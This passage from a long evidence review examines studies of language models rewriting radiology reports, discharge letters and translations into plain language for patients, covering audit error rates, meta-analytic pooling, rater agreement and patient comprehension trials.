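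Voting can't be applied directly to letters, because five drafts will all be worded differently. For free text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team of agents against several independent drafts plus one further model call that reads them all. Agents could vote on single claims instead, but the panel's rule of keeping only what two agents support could remove something that only one agent reported, such as a follow-up scan, from a patient's letter.

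### Instructions that tie the text to the evidence

A cheaper change is to keep the number of agents the same and tighten the prompt. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 500 artificial records like those a menstrual-health app collects, with entries such as cycle day, sleep, heart rate and symptoms. A program generated the records from known physiological relationships and left some entries blank, as real users do.

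Three models each summarized every record for the user under three conditions, producing 4,500 summaries. The plain prompt only asked for a summary. A stricter prompt told the model to stick to the recorded facts, preserve any uncertainty and avoid diagnoses. The third condition added everyday definitions of medical terms from a database. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with definitions |
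|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | 24.2% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Uncertain points stated as definite | 29.7% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Recorded entries left out | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Tone (0 = reassuring, 1 = alarming) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Grade level | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

Certainty shifts became less common with each step for all three models, but the text became about two and a half school grades harder to read. The other gains varied. Adding definitions cut the share of recorded entries that GPT-4o left out from 21.9% to 13.0%, while the small model Phi-4-mini left out slightly more. The strict prompt made every model's tone more alarming, and the definitions made it calmer again. Neither change is in itself an improvement, because the measure didn't account for whether the record gave cause for alarm.

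One pair of summaries shows where the extra difficulty comes from. For a user who had noted "Feeling a bit off today", GPT-4o's plain summary ran to 92 words at grade 8.1. The version with strict instructions and definitions ran to 191 words at grade 10.0 and included the detail that the data "has a confidence score of 0.86", which is faithful to the record but of little use to her. The grade may overstate some of the added difficulty, since the formula counts the syllables of a medical term but doesn't account for the definition beside it.

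The improvement in certainty is also less secure than it looks in the table. Software checked for words such as "may" and "likely" in claims about incomplete or doubtful records, so a model that follows an instruction to hedge will score better even if it hedges the wrong things. The summaries also grew longer, and the average number of uncertain points in each rose from 1.17 to 2.70. Multiplying these averages by the shares in the table gives roughly 0.35 overconfident statements per plain summary and 0.67 per summary with strict instructions and definitions. Users may therefore have seen more overconfident statements, even though a smaller share of the uncertain points was overconfident.

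Ayadi and colleagues did not check any of their automatic measures against human judgment, and they describe their results as evidence of consistency with the record, not of clinical safety. The three models they tested are well behind current models, which may need less prompting to keep hedging words such as "likely".

### Summaries fitted to the reader

Personalising the text might make it easier to follow without removing content. Chan and colleagues tested this with 50 American adults who had no medical training. Each participant read plain-language summaries of three Cochrane reviews, written by human experts. For three other reviews, participants asked a chatbot questions and then read a new summary that a model had tailored to those questions.

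On questions with right answers, the participants averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Five scored more than a point lower, and some of these five had chatbot conversations that strayed from the review's findings into speculation.

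Personalisation may not fully explain the improvement. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the personalised ones. The personalised summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words instead of 398, and the chatbot had already answered questions about the same research. Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had understood.

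Chan and colleagues separately measured how much personalisation reduced safety by giving five models survey information about the readers. All five models' summaries became less faithful. For GPT-5.2, the faithfulness score fell from 0.976 without personalisation to 0.952 when the prompt listed the reader's details, and to 0.923 when it presented them as a first-person story. The story format also led some smaller models to add biased statements about social groups. Qwen3-4B did this most often, in 6.5% of its summaries, while the two GPT models never did.

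The gain and the loss of faithfulness were measured on different texts. The 50 participants read summaries based on their questions, not their survey profiles, and these might have been more or less faithful than the profile-based ones. The source texts were also research abstracts. In a letter about a scan, personal details would give a model more opportunities to make unsupported links. For example, if the prompt mentioned that the patient smokes, the model might attribute the lung nodule in the invented CT report to smoking, though the radiologist gave no cause.

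### Cleaner examples

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked in the training examples for the cause of models' unsupported statements. They compared 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital wrote for patients with the short account of each hospital stay that a model would receive, and found 286 statements that the accounts did not support.

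Most of these extra facts were probably not mistakes, since a doctor may mention something from another part of the record or a change made just before the patient went home. But a model trained on only the source and the summary may learn to add facts that its source doesn't support. One trained model, for instance, wrote that a patient should increase her diabetes medicine to a dose that its source did not mention.

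The team removed or replaced the unsupported statements by hand, then compared models given the original examples with models given the cleaned ones. They trained Llama 2 on 100 examples and gave GPT-4 either five examples in its prompt or none. The two medical students then counted the errors in 20 new summaries from each version.

| Model and examples | Unsupported statements per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
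|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples reduced Llama 2's unsupported statements by 40%. GPT-4's fell from 14 to 8 across 20 summaries, a difference that Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal. GPT-4 made 9 with no examples, so the cleaned examples were little better than none, though the original ones may have added errors.

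Both models are long out of date, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems. Replacing Llama 2 with GPT-4 removed more errors than cleaning the data did, which agrees with what Jang and colleagues found later. The results are still a useful warning for hospitals that plan to train a small model on their own past letters, because the model may copy the doctors' habit of adding facts without having the doctors' knowledge. Cleaning the examples barely changed the number of missing facts for either model. The team had removed unsupported statements from the doctors' summaries but had not added what the doctors left out.

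## What clinicians find when they audit rewritten reports

Most of the controlled experiments used software to count errors. In an audit, clinicians instead compare lay rewrites with the source reports and either list the mistakes or score the rewrites. Scores usually run from 1 to 5, where 5 means the clinician strongly agrees with a statement such as "this version is factually correct". Most audits cover radiology reports.

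The review by Alabed and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, combines the results of 38 studies covering 12,922 rewrites and 121 clinicians. The table gives the clinicians' average ratings.

| Measure | Average out of 5 (95% confidence interval) | Studies | Rewrites | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.45 (4.27–4.63) | 27 | 11,400 | 108 |
| Completeness | 4.53 (4.30–4.76) | 14 | 1,113 | 68 |
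| Fit to release to patients | 3.93 (3.10–4.77) | 3 | 165 | 16 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 (3.10–4.51) | 6 | 122 | 42 |

Clinicians seem more willing to call a text accurate than harmless. This comparison is rough, because far fewer studies assessed harm and those studies may have used worse rewrites. A high average score can also hide a minority of bad letters. If 86% of letters scored 5 and 14% scored 1, the average would still be about 4.4.

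The team also combined counts of faulty letters and found errors in about 7.2% of rewrites (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 10.0%) and clinically significant errors in 0.9% (0.6% to 1.5%).

### Why the pooled error rate is higher than the simple one

The 7.2% comes from 13 studies, in which clinicians found 353 faulty rewrites among 7,774. Dividing one number by the other gives only 4.5%. The two figures differ because simple division counts every letter equally, so large studies dominate. Alabed and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has its own true error rate and estimates the average of those rates. In its usual form, each study's weight is:

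weight = 1 ÷ (the study's sampling variance + the variance between studies)

A large study has a small sampling variance. But if true rates differ a lot between studies, the between-study variance is much bigger than the sampling variance, and all the studies get similar weights.

Suppose one study finds 20 faulty letters in 1,000 (2%) and another finds 6 in 50 (12%). Combining the counts gives 26 in 1,050, or 2.5%. A random-effects meta-analysis instead weights each study by 1 ÷ (sampling variance + between-study variance). The sampling variances here are about 0.00002 and 0.0021. If the between-study variance is 0.004, the weights are about 249 and 164, and the pooled rate is 6.0%. This rate is higher because the small study gets 40% of the weight, even though it has only about 5% of the letters.

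Pooling raised the error rate in the real data, so the smaller studies must have tended to find more errors. Perhaps their clinicians read more closely, or their reports were harder. Neither figure predicts the rate at a particular hospital. The interval of 5.1% to 10.0% reflects uncertainty about the average study, and individual hospitals' rates could fall well outside it. Alabed and colleagues describe the variation between studies as very high and say they could not adjust for its likely causes, which include the type of scan, the model and the raters' experience.

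The studies also tested old models. OpenAI's models appear in 35 of the 38 studies (92%), most often GPT-4. The models' age matters because clinicians rated GPT-4 more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with average scores of 4.77 and 4.09.

### What 0.9% would mean for a million patients

At a rate of 0.9%, a million letters would include 9,000 with a clinically significant error (confidence interval 6,000 to 15,000). At the same rate, the children's hospitals at Stanford and Duke would have sent out about 3,500 letters with such errors in just under two years if they had rewritten every imaging report.

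The evidence for the 0.9% is thin, since it rests on two studies and 38 faulty rewrites among 4,037, and it may apply only to GPT-3.5. Alabed and colleagues don't name the two studies in their main text, but they can be tentatively inferred from the total. Among the GPT-3.5 studies in the review, one by Sterling and colleagues covered 1,982 reports, and *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2024) covered 685. Together they give exactly 4,037 if the second study counted three texts for each report (1,982 + 3 × 685). If this inference is right, the rate for current models could be much lower.

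Small audits can't establish how rare clinically significant errors are. If 0.9% of letters contained one, a sample of 100 letters would still have about a 40% chance (0.991¹⁰⁰) of containing none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 letters and find no such errors. Most of the 2026 audits cover 100 letters or fewer, so they are more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes models make than for measuring how often dangerous ones occur.

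### Radiology audits from 2026

*Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the Royal Marsden, a British cancer hospital, in which GPT-4 rewrote 60 CT reports, half on colorectal cancer and half on lung cancer. The model wrote a summary and a full-length version of each report, and three radiologists read all 120 texts. They scored 65% of the summaries and 70% of the full-length versions above 4 out of 5 for factual correctness.

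The radiologists' written comments were most often about incorrect statements, with 28 comments. If no radiologist made this complaint twice about the same text, these comments cover between 10 and 28 of the 120 texts (8% to 23%). The next most common complaint was complex terminology, with 18 comments, 12 of them about the summaries. A likely reason is that the prompt asked for a summary "in professional language" that someone could easily explain to a patient.

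Several of the worst lines used a plain word that was nearly right. One text described a bowel cancer patient's lung metastases as "lung cancer spots", which the patient could take to mean a second cancer. Another used "tumour" for a liver haemangioma, which is a benign growth of blood vessels. A third gave a radiologist the false impression that the patient had stable disease outside the liver.

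The radiologists preferred the summaries for lung cancer and the full-length versions for colorectal cancer. A different group of three radiologists read each set, so the difference could just as easily reflect their tastes as a need for a different format for each cancer.

*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two open models that ran on University Hospital Bonn's own computers. All three were June 2024 versions. Each model rewrote 60 fictional German reports, and two radiologists identified the errors by consensus.

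| Model | Reports with a potentially harmful error | Harmful errors in all | Minor inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 5 | 2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 | 4 |

In one harmful error that Proff and colleagues cite, the rewrite names hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, when the original report describes metastases from elsewhere. GPT-4o produced no faulty reports, but its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Its advantage over Llama, which produced five, is also less certain than the published p value of 0.025 suggests, because an exact test gives 0.06. One of the two reviewers had helped write the fictional reports, so he knew better than an outsider what each was meant to say, but he was also already familiar with them when he reviewed the rewrites.

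A newer model, GPT-5, did well in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues, 2026). It rewrote 100 real reports in February 2026, and three orthopaedic surgeons compared each text with its source. The share of texts that all three scored at least 4 out of 5 was 91% for accuracy and 86% each for completeness and low risk of misleading the patient. The team re-read the 20 texts that had received any lower score and found that they left out findings or made them sound smaller or milder than the radiologist had. Such a text may reassure a patient who has a serious tear, even if every sentence in it is true.

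The prompt also asked GPT-5 which findings need treatment and what the patient should do or avoid. Shoulder MRI reports seldom cover this, so the model had to give general advice without knowing the patient's symptoms or examination results. The surgeons scored each text as a whole, and nobody separately checked the advice, even though it's the part a patient is most likely to act on.

Audit scores for successive models don't show whether accuracy has improved. In Sunshine, Honce and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, radiologists judged that GPT-4 represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well in 100 of 120 ratings (83%). OpenAI's later model o1 got the equivalent marks for accuracy in 69 of 90 ratings (77%), according to AuntMinnie's *LLM could help translate radiology reports for patients*, a news report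 on an April 2026 study. The first study used brain and spine scans and the second used emergency reports, with different radiologists, so the lower figure doesn't mean that o1 is worse. In the o1 study, 89 of the 90 ratings called the text useful to patients, so at least 20 ratings called a text useful without giving it one of the top two grades for accuracy.

### Longer documents lose more

Discharge summaries and clinic letters cover several diagnoses, medicines and appointments, so a rewrite can leave out more. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language and Format* (Zaretsky et al., 2024), GPT-4 rewrote 50 discharge summaries and two physicians reviewed each rewrite. The physicians gave the top mark for accuracy in 54 of the 100 reviews and rated the rewrite entirely complete in 56. They raised a safety concern in 18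 reviews, usually about an omission, and also found several invented statements.

Twelve medical experts rated rewritten cardiology summaries in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025). When the model rewrote the full text at once, they agreed that the result was harmless in 50 of 60 ratings and complete in 47. When it worked segment by segment, the figures rose to 53 and 55. The improvement in completeness, from 78% to 92%, just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), but it is plausible because a model that handles one section at a time has less opportunity to skip one. Agreement that the text was correct fell slightly, from 51 ratings to 48.

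*Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with physicians doing the same job, which neither of the previous two teams did. The study took place at a clinic in Ulm, Germany, for older people at risk of falls. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics card, rewrote 64 outpatient reports, and two specialist physicians each rewrote half of the same reports by hand. A geriatrician and a sports scientist then rated both versions without knowing who had written which.

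Both raters found the physicians' versions more complete. The sports scientist rated the model's versions more correct, while the geriatrician saw no significant difference in correctness. The physicians' versions were also much longer, averaging 2,510 characters against the model's 1,523. Reimann and colleagues suggest that length explains the gap in completeness and that neither the physicians nor the model has an advantage at equal length. Their data can't establish this. For one rater, the estimated odds ratio for authorship was 0.17, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 18.5, which is compatible with a large advantage for either.

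The physicians' versions varied widely in length (a standard deviation of 1,079 characters), as one would expect when some patients have far more wrong with them than others. The model's versions varied much less (163 characters). The model was filling in a fixed template under instructions that favoured brevity, so it probably cut the most from the reports of the most complicated patients.

In 48 cases, at least one rater had marked the model's version as less complete. The team rechecked these for "crucial" omissions, meaning ones with an immediate and direct effect on treatment, and found three: a recommendation for an MRI scan and two referrals to hospital. That is 3 of 64 letters, or 4.7%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 13%. Nobody checked the physicians' versions for crucial omissions, so there is no physician rate to compare this with. One of the people who decided which omissions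 were crucial had also written half of the physicians' versions.

The three omissions disappeared when the team tried Gemma 4, the next version of the model. This is encouraging, but the team only retested the old model's failures. To find new ones, someone would have to audit all 64 letters again.

### Errors in translated rewrites

A hospital may also want the model to translate simplified reports for patients who read another language. Both simplification and translation can introduce mistakes, and fewer clinicians can check the translated version. In the New Delhi pipeline that Garg and colleagues validated, one of the three inaccurate cases was wrong only in Hindi.

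Translating a report without simplifying it can introduce errors. Silverberg reported for the Radiological Society of North America that a team led by Terzis had GPT-4o translate German radiology reports into four languages. The English translations were the most accurate. Of 16 potentially harmful errors, nine were in the Russian versions, and many came from word-for-word translation or from German medical abbreviations that the model misread. A lay rewrite could avoid some of these errors if the model first expanded the abbreviations correctly.

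Naidu and colleagues describe a similar pattern across several studies, in which experts rated translations into widely used languages higher than translations into languages with less training text or more complex word forms. Better prompts help only partly. In one study of Hindi translations, a revised prompt raised a standard score for overlap with reference translations from 0.098 to 0.281, but clinicians still found omissions that affected the diagnosis.

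Spanish translations have had better results. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, Wendy Sun, Omar Arnaout and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify 500 reports on brain and spine scans and translate some of them. Two neuroradiologists checked for omissions, invented information and imprecise wording. Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* says they found low rates of clinically relevant errors but gives no counts. In blinded ratings, the Spanish translations did not differ significantly from those by human experts. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, which used Claude Sonnet, only one translation needed further review, and it contained vocabulary that varies between Spanish-speaking regions.

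In the o1 study, interpreters scored the model's translations into Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin at 4 out of 5 and Google Translate's at 3. But interpreters are experts in language, and one who compares the Spanish with the English will correctly approve the translation even if the English rewrite left out the follow-up scan, so the patient won't hear about it. To catch this, someone has to compare the final text with the source report.

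*Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared patient-friendly Arabic versions of five reports, produced by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini in February 2026. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast imaging. Category 2 means benign, category 3 means probably benign but in need of another look, and category 6 means proven cancer. A translation that blurs 2 and 3 could lead a patient to miss her follow-up. Fifty radiologists rated the texts without knowing which model had written each one, giving Gemini an average of 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03.

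None of the 15 translations confused left and right. But the prompt had told the models to preserve the side, and finding no errors in 15 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in five. Using 50 radiologists makes the ranking of these 15 texts more reliable, but it doesn't make up for having only five source reports.

### Which distortions recur

The table sorts the errors from these audits into the six types from the first section.

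| Distortion | Examples | Where clinicians reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A recommended MRI scan; two hospital referrals; lymphangitis (spread of cancer along lymph vessels) | Ribeiro, Reimann, Erdem, Zaretsky, Garg |
| Addition | An operation that the report does not mention | Garg, Zaretsky |
| Contradiction | Primary liver cancer in place of metastases | Proff, Ribeiro |
| Certainty shift | No separate count in these audits | None |
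| Severity shift | Shoulder findings that sound milder than in the report; scar-like thickening presented as a recurrence | Erdem, Garg |
| Misleading lay word | "Tumour" for a haemangioma; "lung cancer spots" for bowel cancer in the lung | Ribeiro |

Omissions are the most widespread problem, occurring in both short scan reports and long letters, and with models from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Contradictions are prominent in the audits of older and smaller models, whereas the low-scoring texts in the GPT-5 audit were faulty because they omitted or played down information. One audit of one kind of scan can't establish a trend, but the result fits the expectation that, as models improve, they will stop making false statements before they can reliably identify the information a patient needs.

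The blank row for loss of uncertainty is surprising, because simplification easily removes words such as "likely". Erdem and colleagues looked for this fault when they re-read the low-rated texts and reported no cases. The other teams' forms had no item for it, and a rater scoring "accuracy" may well accept "a benign growth" for "likely adenoma".

The smallest models also write incoherently. Researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tested four families of small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 50 Spanish medical reports. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) reports that all four families removed key details, invented or altered facts, and wrote fragmented sentences with abrupt jumps. The incoherence is at least easy to notice, unlike some missing or altered facts. The article gives no error counts.

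### How far clinicians agree

A typical study in Alabed and colleagues' review had three clinicians. With so few, one strict reader can change the result. In the GPT-5 audit, the surgeons gave 39 low marks (3 or below), and one surgeon gave 32 of them. Of the 20 texts with any low mark, 14 had low marks only from that surgeon, without whom the team would have re-examined six texts instead of 20. No text got a low mark from two surgeons on the same measure.

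In Erdem and colleagues' study, Gwet's AC2 was between 0.93 and 0.98, which is nearly perfect agreement, while Krippendorff's α was about zero, which is no better than chance. These results can both be right when raters mark down very few letters. Suppose that two surgeons each mark down 5 letters in 100 and never choose the same one. They agree on 90 letters, but two people who marked down 5% at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Cohen's κ, which works on a similar principle to α, is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. The surgeons agree that most letters are good but not on which ones are bad, which is what matters for a safety check.

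The breast imaging audit has a similar problem. Alarifi and colleagues estimated that differences between radiologists accounted for about 75 times as much of the variation in scores as differences between reports (0.374 against 0.005). Scores on the form's eight items, which included grammar, completeness and clinical safety, were so highly correlated (above 0.90) that the radiologists were in effect giving one general mark. We can therefore infer little from a high "clinical safety" score except that the rater liked the text.

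Raters also usually know that a model wrote the text, which may make them stricter or more lenient. Alabed and colleagues point out that this is difficult to hide because model-written text has a recognisable style. Even in Ulm, where the raters were blinded, one set of letters was shorter and much more uniform than the other, which could have revealed its author.

Finally, auditors define harm differently. A rewrite of the invented CT report could be correct in every sentence but leave out the adrenal scan. Proff and colleagues define harmful errors as misdiagnoses and explanations that point to another disease or make the patient's disease seem worse, so they might not count this omission. The Ulm team treated one missing MRI recommendation as crucial but classed missing follow-up examinations, which were common, as not crucial, so it could have classed the omission either way. At the Royal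 Marsden, a comment on the omission would probably have gone under "missing information" and not "adds harm". The omission would count as a clinically significant error under the definition in the first section, which includes anything that could change what the patient does next.

Letters of the same quality may therefore have a harm rate of 0% at one hospital and 5% at another. Alabed and colleagues call for standard measures. One candidate is MedVAL's four-level risk scale, on which a missing scan counts as an error.

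## What studies with patients and lay readers show

Researchers can audit a letter to establish that it agrees with its source report, but they need readers to find out whether patients understand it correctly. In most studies, researchers ask readers how well they understood the letter (perceived understanding). In fewer studies, they ask readers questions with right answers (tested understanding).

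### Why a wrong letter can get a high rating

Patients and other lay readers found lay rewrites of radiology reports easier to understand than the originals in the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined. On average, they rated the originals 2.16 out of 5 for understanding and the rewrites 4.04. In ten of the studies, the same people rated both versions, and the rewrites scored an average of 2.00 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46).

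A fluent but wrong letter could get the same score of 4.04. One faulty letter about the invented CT report put the adrenal lump on the wrong side, called it harmless and said the patient needed no further tests. She would probably find the letter very clear, and if asked what to do next, she would confidently answer "nothing". She couldn't check the letter against the original report, because she couldn't understand that report.

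Data from Proff and colleagues fit this worry. Their 21 lay readers rated the original reports 1.5 out of 5, GPT-4o's rewrites 4.4 and Llama-3-70B's 4.3. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. Yet radiologists in the same study found potentially harmful errors in some of Llama's rewrites but none of GPT-4o's.

Testing readers' comprehension can reveal errors in a rewritten letter only if the answer key comes from the source report. If researchers base the questions and answers on the letter, and the letter wrongly says that no further tests are needed, readers who repeat that error are marked correct.

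### The Tübingen study

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, tested 48 standardised patients, people whom medical schools train to act as patients. Each played a patient with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or diabetic kidney disease. They read the hospital's discharge letter and a version for patients that GPT-4 had written from it, in random order, and answered open questions after each one. The letter stayed on the screen, so the questions tested whether they could find and understand information, not whether they could remember it.

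For each case, four physicians had listed beforehand 24 points that a patient needs to know to stay safe at home, such as a changed medicine, a warning symptom or an appointment. Two clinicians, who were not told which letter a participant had read, marked each point as fully stated, partly stated or missing.

Participants fully stated 45.7% of the points after reading the patient letter, compared with 38.5% after reading the hospital's letter. They missed 24.3% instead of 34.8%, which is about five of 22 points instead of about eight for the average participant. The share of medically incorrect answers was low with both letters and did not differ significantly.

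The gain depended on the subject:

| Points about | Fully stated, hospital letter | Fully stated, patient letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and self-care | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |

The hospital's letters listed medicines in a condensed table, and GPT-4 turned the table into sentences explaining what each drug was for, which seems to have helped readers a lot. It helped much less when readers had to connect several facts, such as the signs of low blood sugar and what to do about them. At least half of the participants missed six of the points, and five of those six required understanding rather than just finding a stated fact.

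### The points that GPT-4 left out

The physicians' list had 72 points across the three cases, but these results cover only 67. GPT-4 omitted the other five from the patient letters, and the researchers excluded them from the scores for both letters. The published gain therefore reflects only how well people took in the points that GPT-4 kept. It doesn't account for what a patient couldn't learn from the letter because GPT-4 left it out.

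About 16 people read each case, so including the five excluded points would add about 80 marks to the 1,073 for each letter. If nobody could state these points after reading the patient letter, and readers of the hospital's letter did as well on them as on the rest, the share missed after the patient letter would rise from 24.3% to 29.6%, against 34.8% for the hospital's letter. The patient letter's advantage would shrink from 10.5 percentage points to about 5, and its advantage in the share of points fully stated would fall from 7 to 4.

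Holderried and colleagues also analyzed all 72 points and report that the overall pattern stayed the same, so GPT-4's letters probably still came out ahead. But the smaller figure is the better guide for a hospital that would send patients only the rewrite. If a hospital sends both documents, patients can still find the five points, but only in the version they find harder to read.

The participants were also not ill, and 24 of the 38 whose education is known had a university degree. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand less of either letter.

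### Larger groups in Turin

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies run in 2023 with an invented Italian letter about chronic lung disease. GPT-4 rewrote the letter, and nobody edited the result. The first study analysed answers from 341 adults recruited through social media. The second analysed answers from 791 medical and nursing students, who read a longer version. Each person read either the original or the rewrite, then answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up.

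| Readers | Original, median score | Rewrite, median score | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public (out of 5) | 2 | 4 | 1.38 |
| Students (out of 6) | 3 | 4 | 0.92 |

The ratings moved the same way. The public's median rating for ease of reading went from 1 to 4 out of 5.

The questionnaire assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even. This is weaker than random assignment, but an odd or even age is unlikely to affect how well someone understands a hospital letter, and the participants did not know there were two versions. Dropout is a bigger concern, because about a quarter of the people in the first study left before finishing the comprehension questions. The whole gain would disappear only if every dropout from the rewrite group had scored 0 and every dropout from the other group had scored 5, which is very unlikely, but a smaller bias is possible.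 The team also knew which letter each person had read when scoring the open answers.

One question, about the date of the follow-up appointment, showed no significant improvement in either study. Bert and colleagues think that both letters stated the date so clearly that there was little room for improvement. This is plausible, but it fits the Tübingen pattern only loosely, since GPT-4's letters there did help with appointments.

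The median score on the questions doubled with the rewritten Turin letter, even though its readability score did not improve. On Gulpease, an Italian formula in which higher scores mean easier text, the public's original letter scored 49.9 and the rewrite 48.6. Bert and colleagues suggest that the formula may not capture improvements in how the letter was organised.

### A much smaller gain for a brain scan

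A more recent trial found almost no benefit. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026) randomly assigned 803 people from an online work platform to read either a real brain MRI report or a version that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote when asked, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" On a seven-point quiz, readers of the simplified version averaged 5.78 and readers of the original 5.61. The difference is statistically significant, but the paper describes it as small.

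The newer model is unlikely to be the reason. Readers of the original already scored 80%, so even a perfect rewrite could have added only 1.39 points. More than four-fifths of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They also earned only 25 cents for a survey that included a 36-item reading test, which gave them little incentive to read carefully.

In Turin, too, the gain depended on what readers already knew. The rewrite raised the median from 1 to 3.5 among people without a healthcare background and from 3 to 4 among people with one.

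*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern. Each participant read four discharge summaries, two in the original wording and two that GPT-4 had put into plain language. According to a January 2026 digest from 2 Minute Medicine, *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, scores on four multiple-choice questions rose by 1.2 points with the plain versions. Ratings of understanding and confidence also rose. The gains were larger for Black and Hispanic participants and for people who reported less health knowledge.

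But only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study, and those who left were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. The study therefore lost many of the people who seemed to have the most to gain, and those most likely to find even the plain version too difficult.

### When the original is already in plain language

If the benefit comes from replacing clinical language, it should disappear when the original is already in plain language. A randomised trial at the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, came close to testing this between October 2025 and February 2026. It used two Cochrane reviews, one about exercise during treatment and the other about psychological support. The 133 patients, whose breast cancer had not spread, received either ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the reviews or Cochrane's own plain-language summaries, all in Croatian. Neither the patients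 nor the staff knew which summaries ChatGPT had written.

The two groups did not differ significantly overall in how strongly they intended to follow the advice, which was the main outcome, or in comprehension, trust, perceived clarity or confidence in their decisions. Results varied somewhat by topic, and patients who read ChatGPT's summary on psychological support were more confident in their decisions. Analyses that the team added afterwards supported equivalence on every measure except confidence.

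This suggests that the gains in Tübingen and Turin came from plain language and better organisation, which a doctor with an hour to spare might also have achieved. The model's advantage is that it can write a letter for every patient, when most would otherwise get none. A hospital whose staff already write good patient letters should expect much smaller gains.

The trial does not rule out one other advantage, fitting the text to the reader. In a study by Chan and colleagues, personalised research summaries beat expert ones, although everyone had read the expert ones first. A research summary also contains nothing about the patient herself, so the result may not fully apply to a letter about her own scan.

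### Studies with hospital patients

Most readers in the studies so far were students, survey respondents or people playing patients. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) included 800 patients in a clinical setting. The researchers first compared three models on 320 radiology reports, and DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do best. They then found that simplified reports improved patients' understanding, both self-reported and objectively measured, and reduced their anxiety.

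The abstract reports that these effects were significant (P < 0.05) but not how large they were. With 800 patients, even a gain too small to matter could reach significance, as in the brain scan trial. Better-educated patients understood more. The researchers also found inconsistent outputs and missing anatomical details, and they recommend using the models to assist radiologists, not to replace their explanations.

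A German team studied 200 adults with cancer, average age 64, who had routine CT scans in April and May 2025. Half received the standard report, and half received a version that Llama 3.3 70B had simplified and radiologists had reviewed. The simplified reports improved comprehension, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*. This is evidence for rewriting with human review, but it doesn't show how well patients would have understood Llama's unreviewed text.

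### Anxiety before and after the patient version

Hospitals also hope that clearer reports will frighten people less. The most striking evidence comes from *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (Sun, Huang and colleagues), which studied 100 heart patients and 85 relatives in Xiamen, China, in early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained each patient's echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) and compared it with the previous one. A clinician reviewed every explanation before the patient saw it.

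On a six-question anxiety scale that runs from 6 to 24, patients averaged 8.38 after the scan, 20.14 after the conventional report and 12.78 after the patient version. Patients and relatives both rated the explanations above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness.

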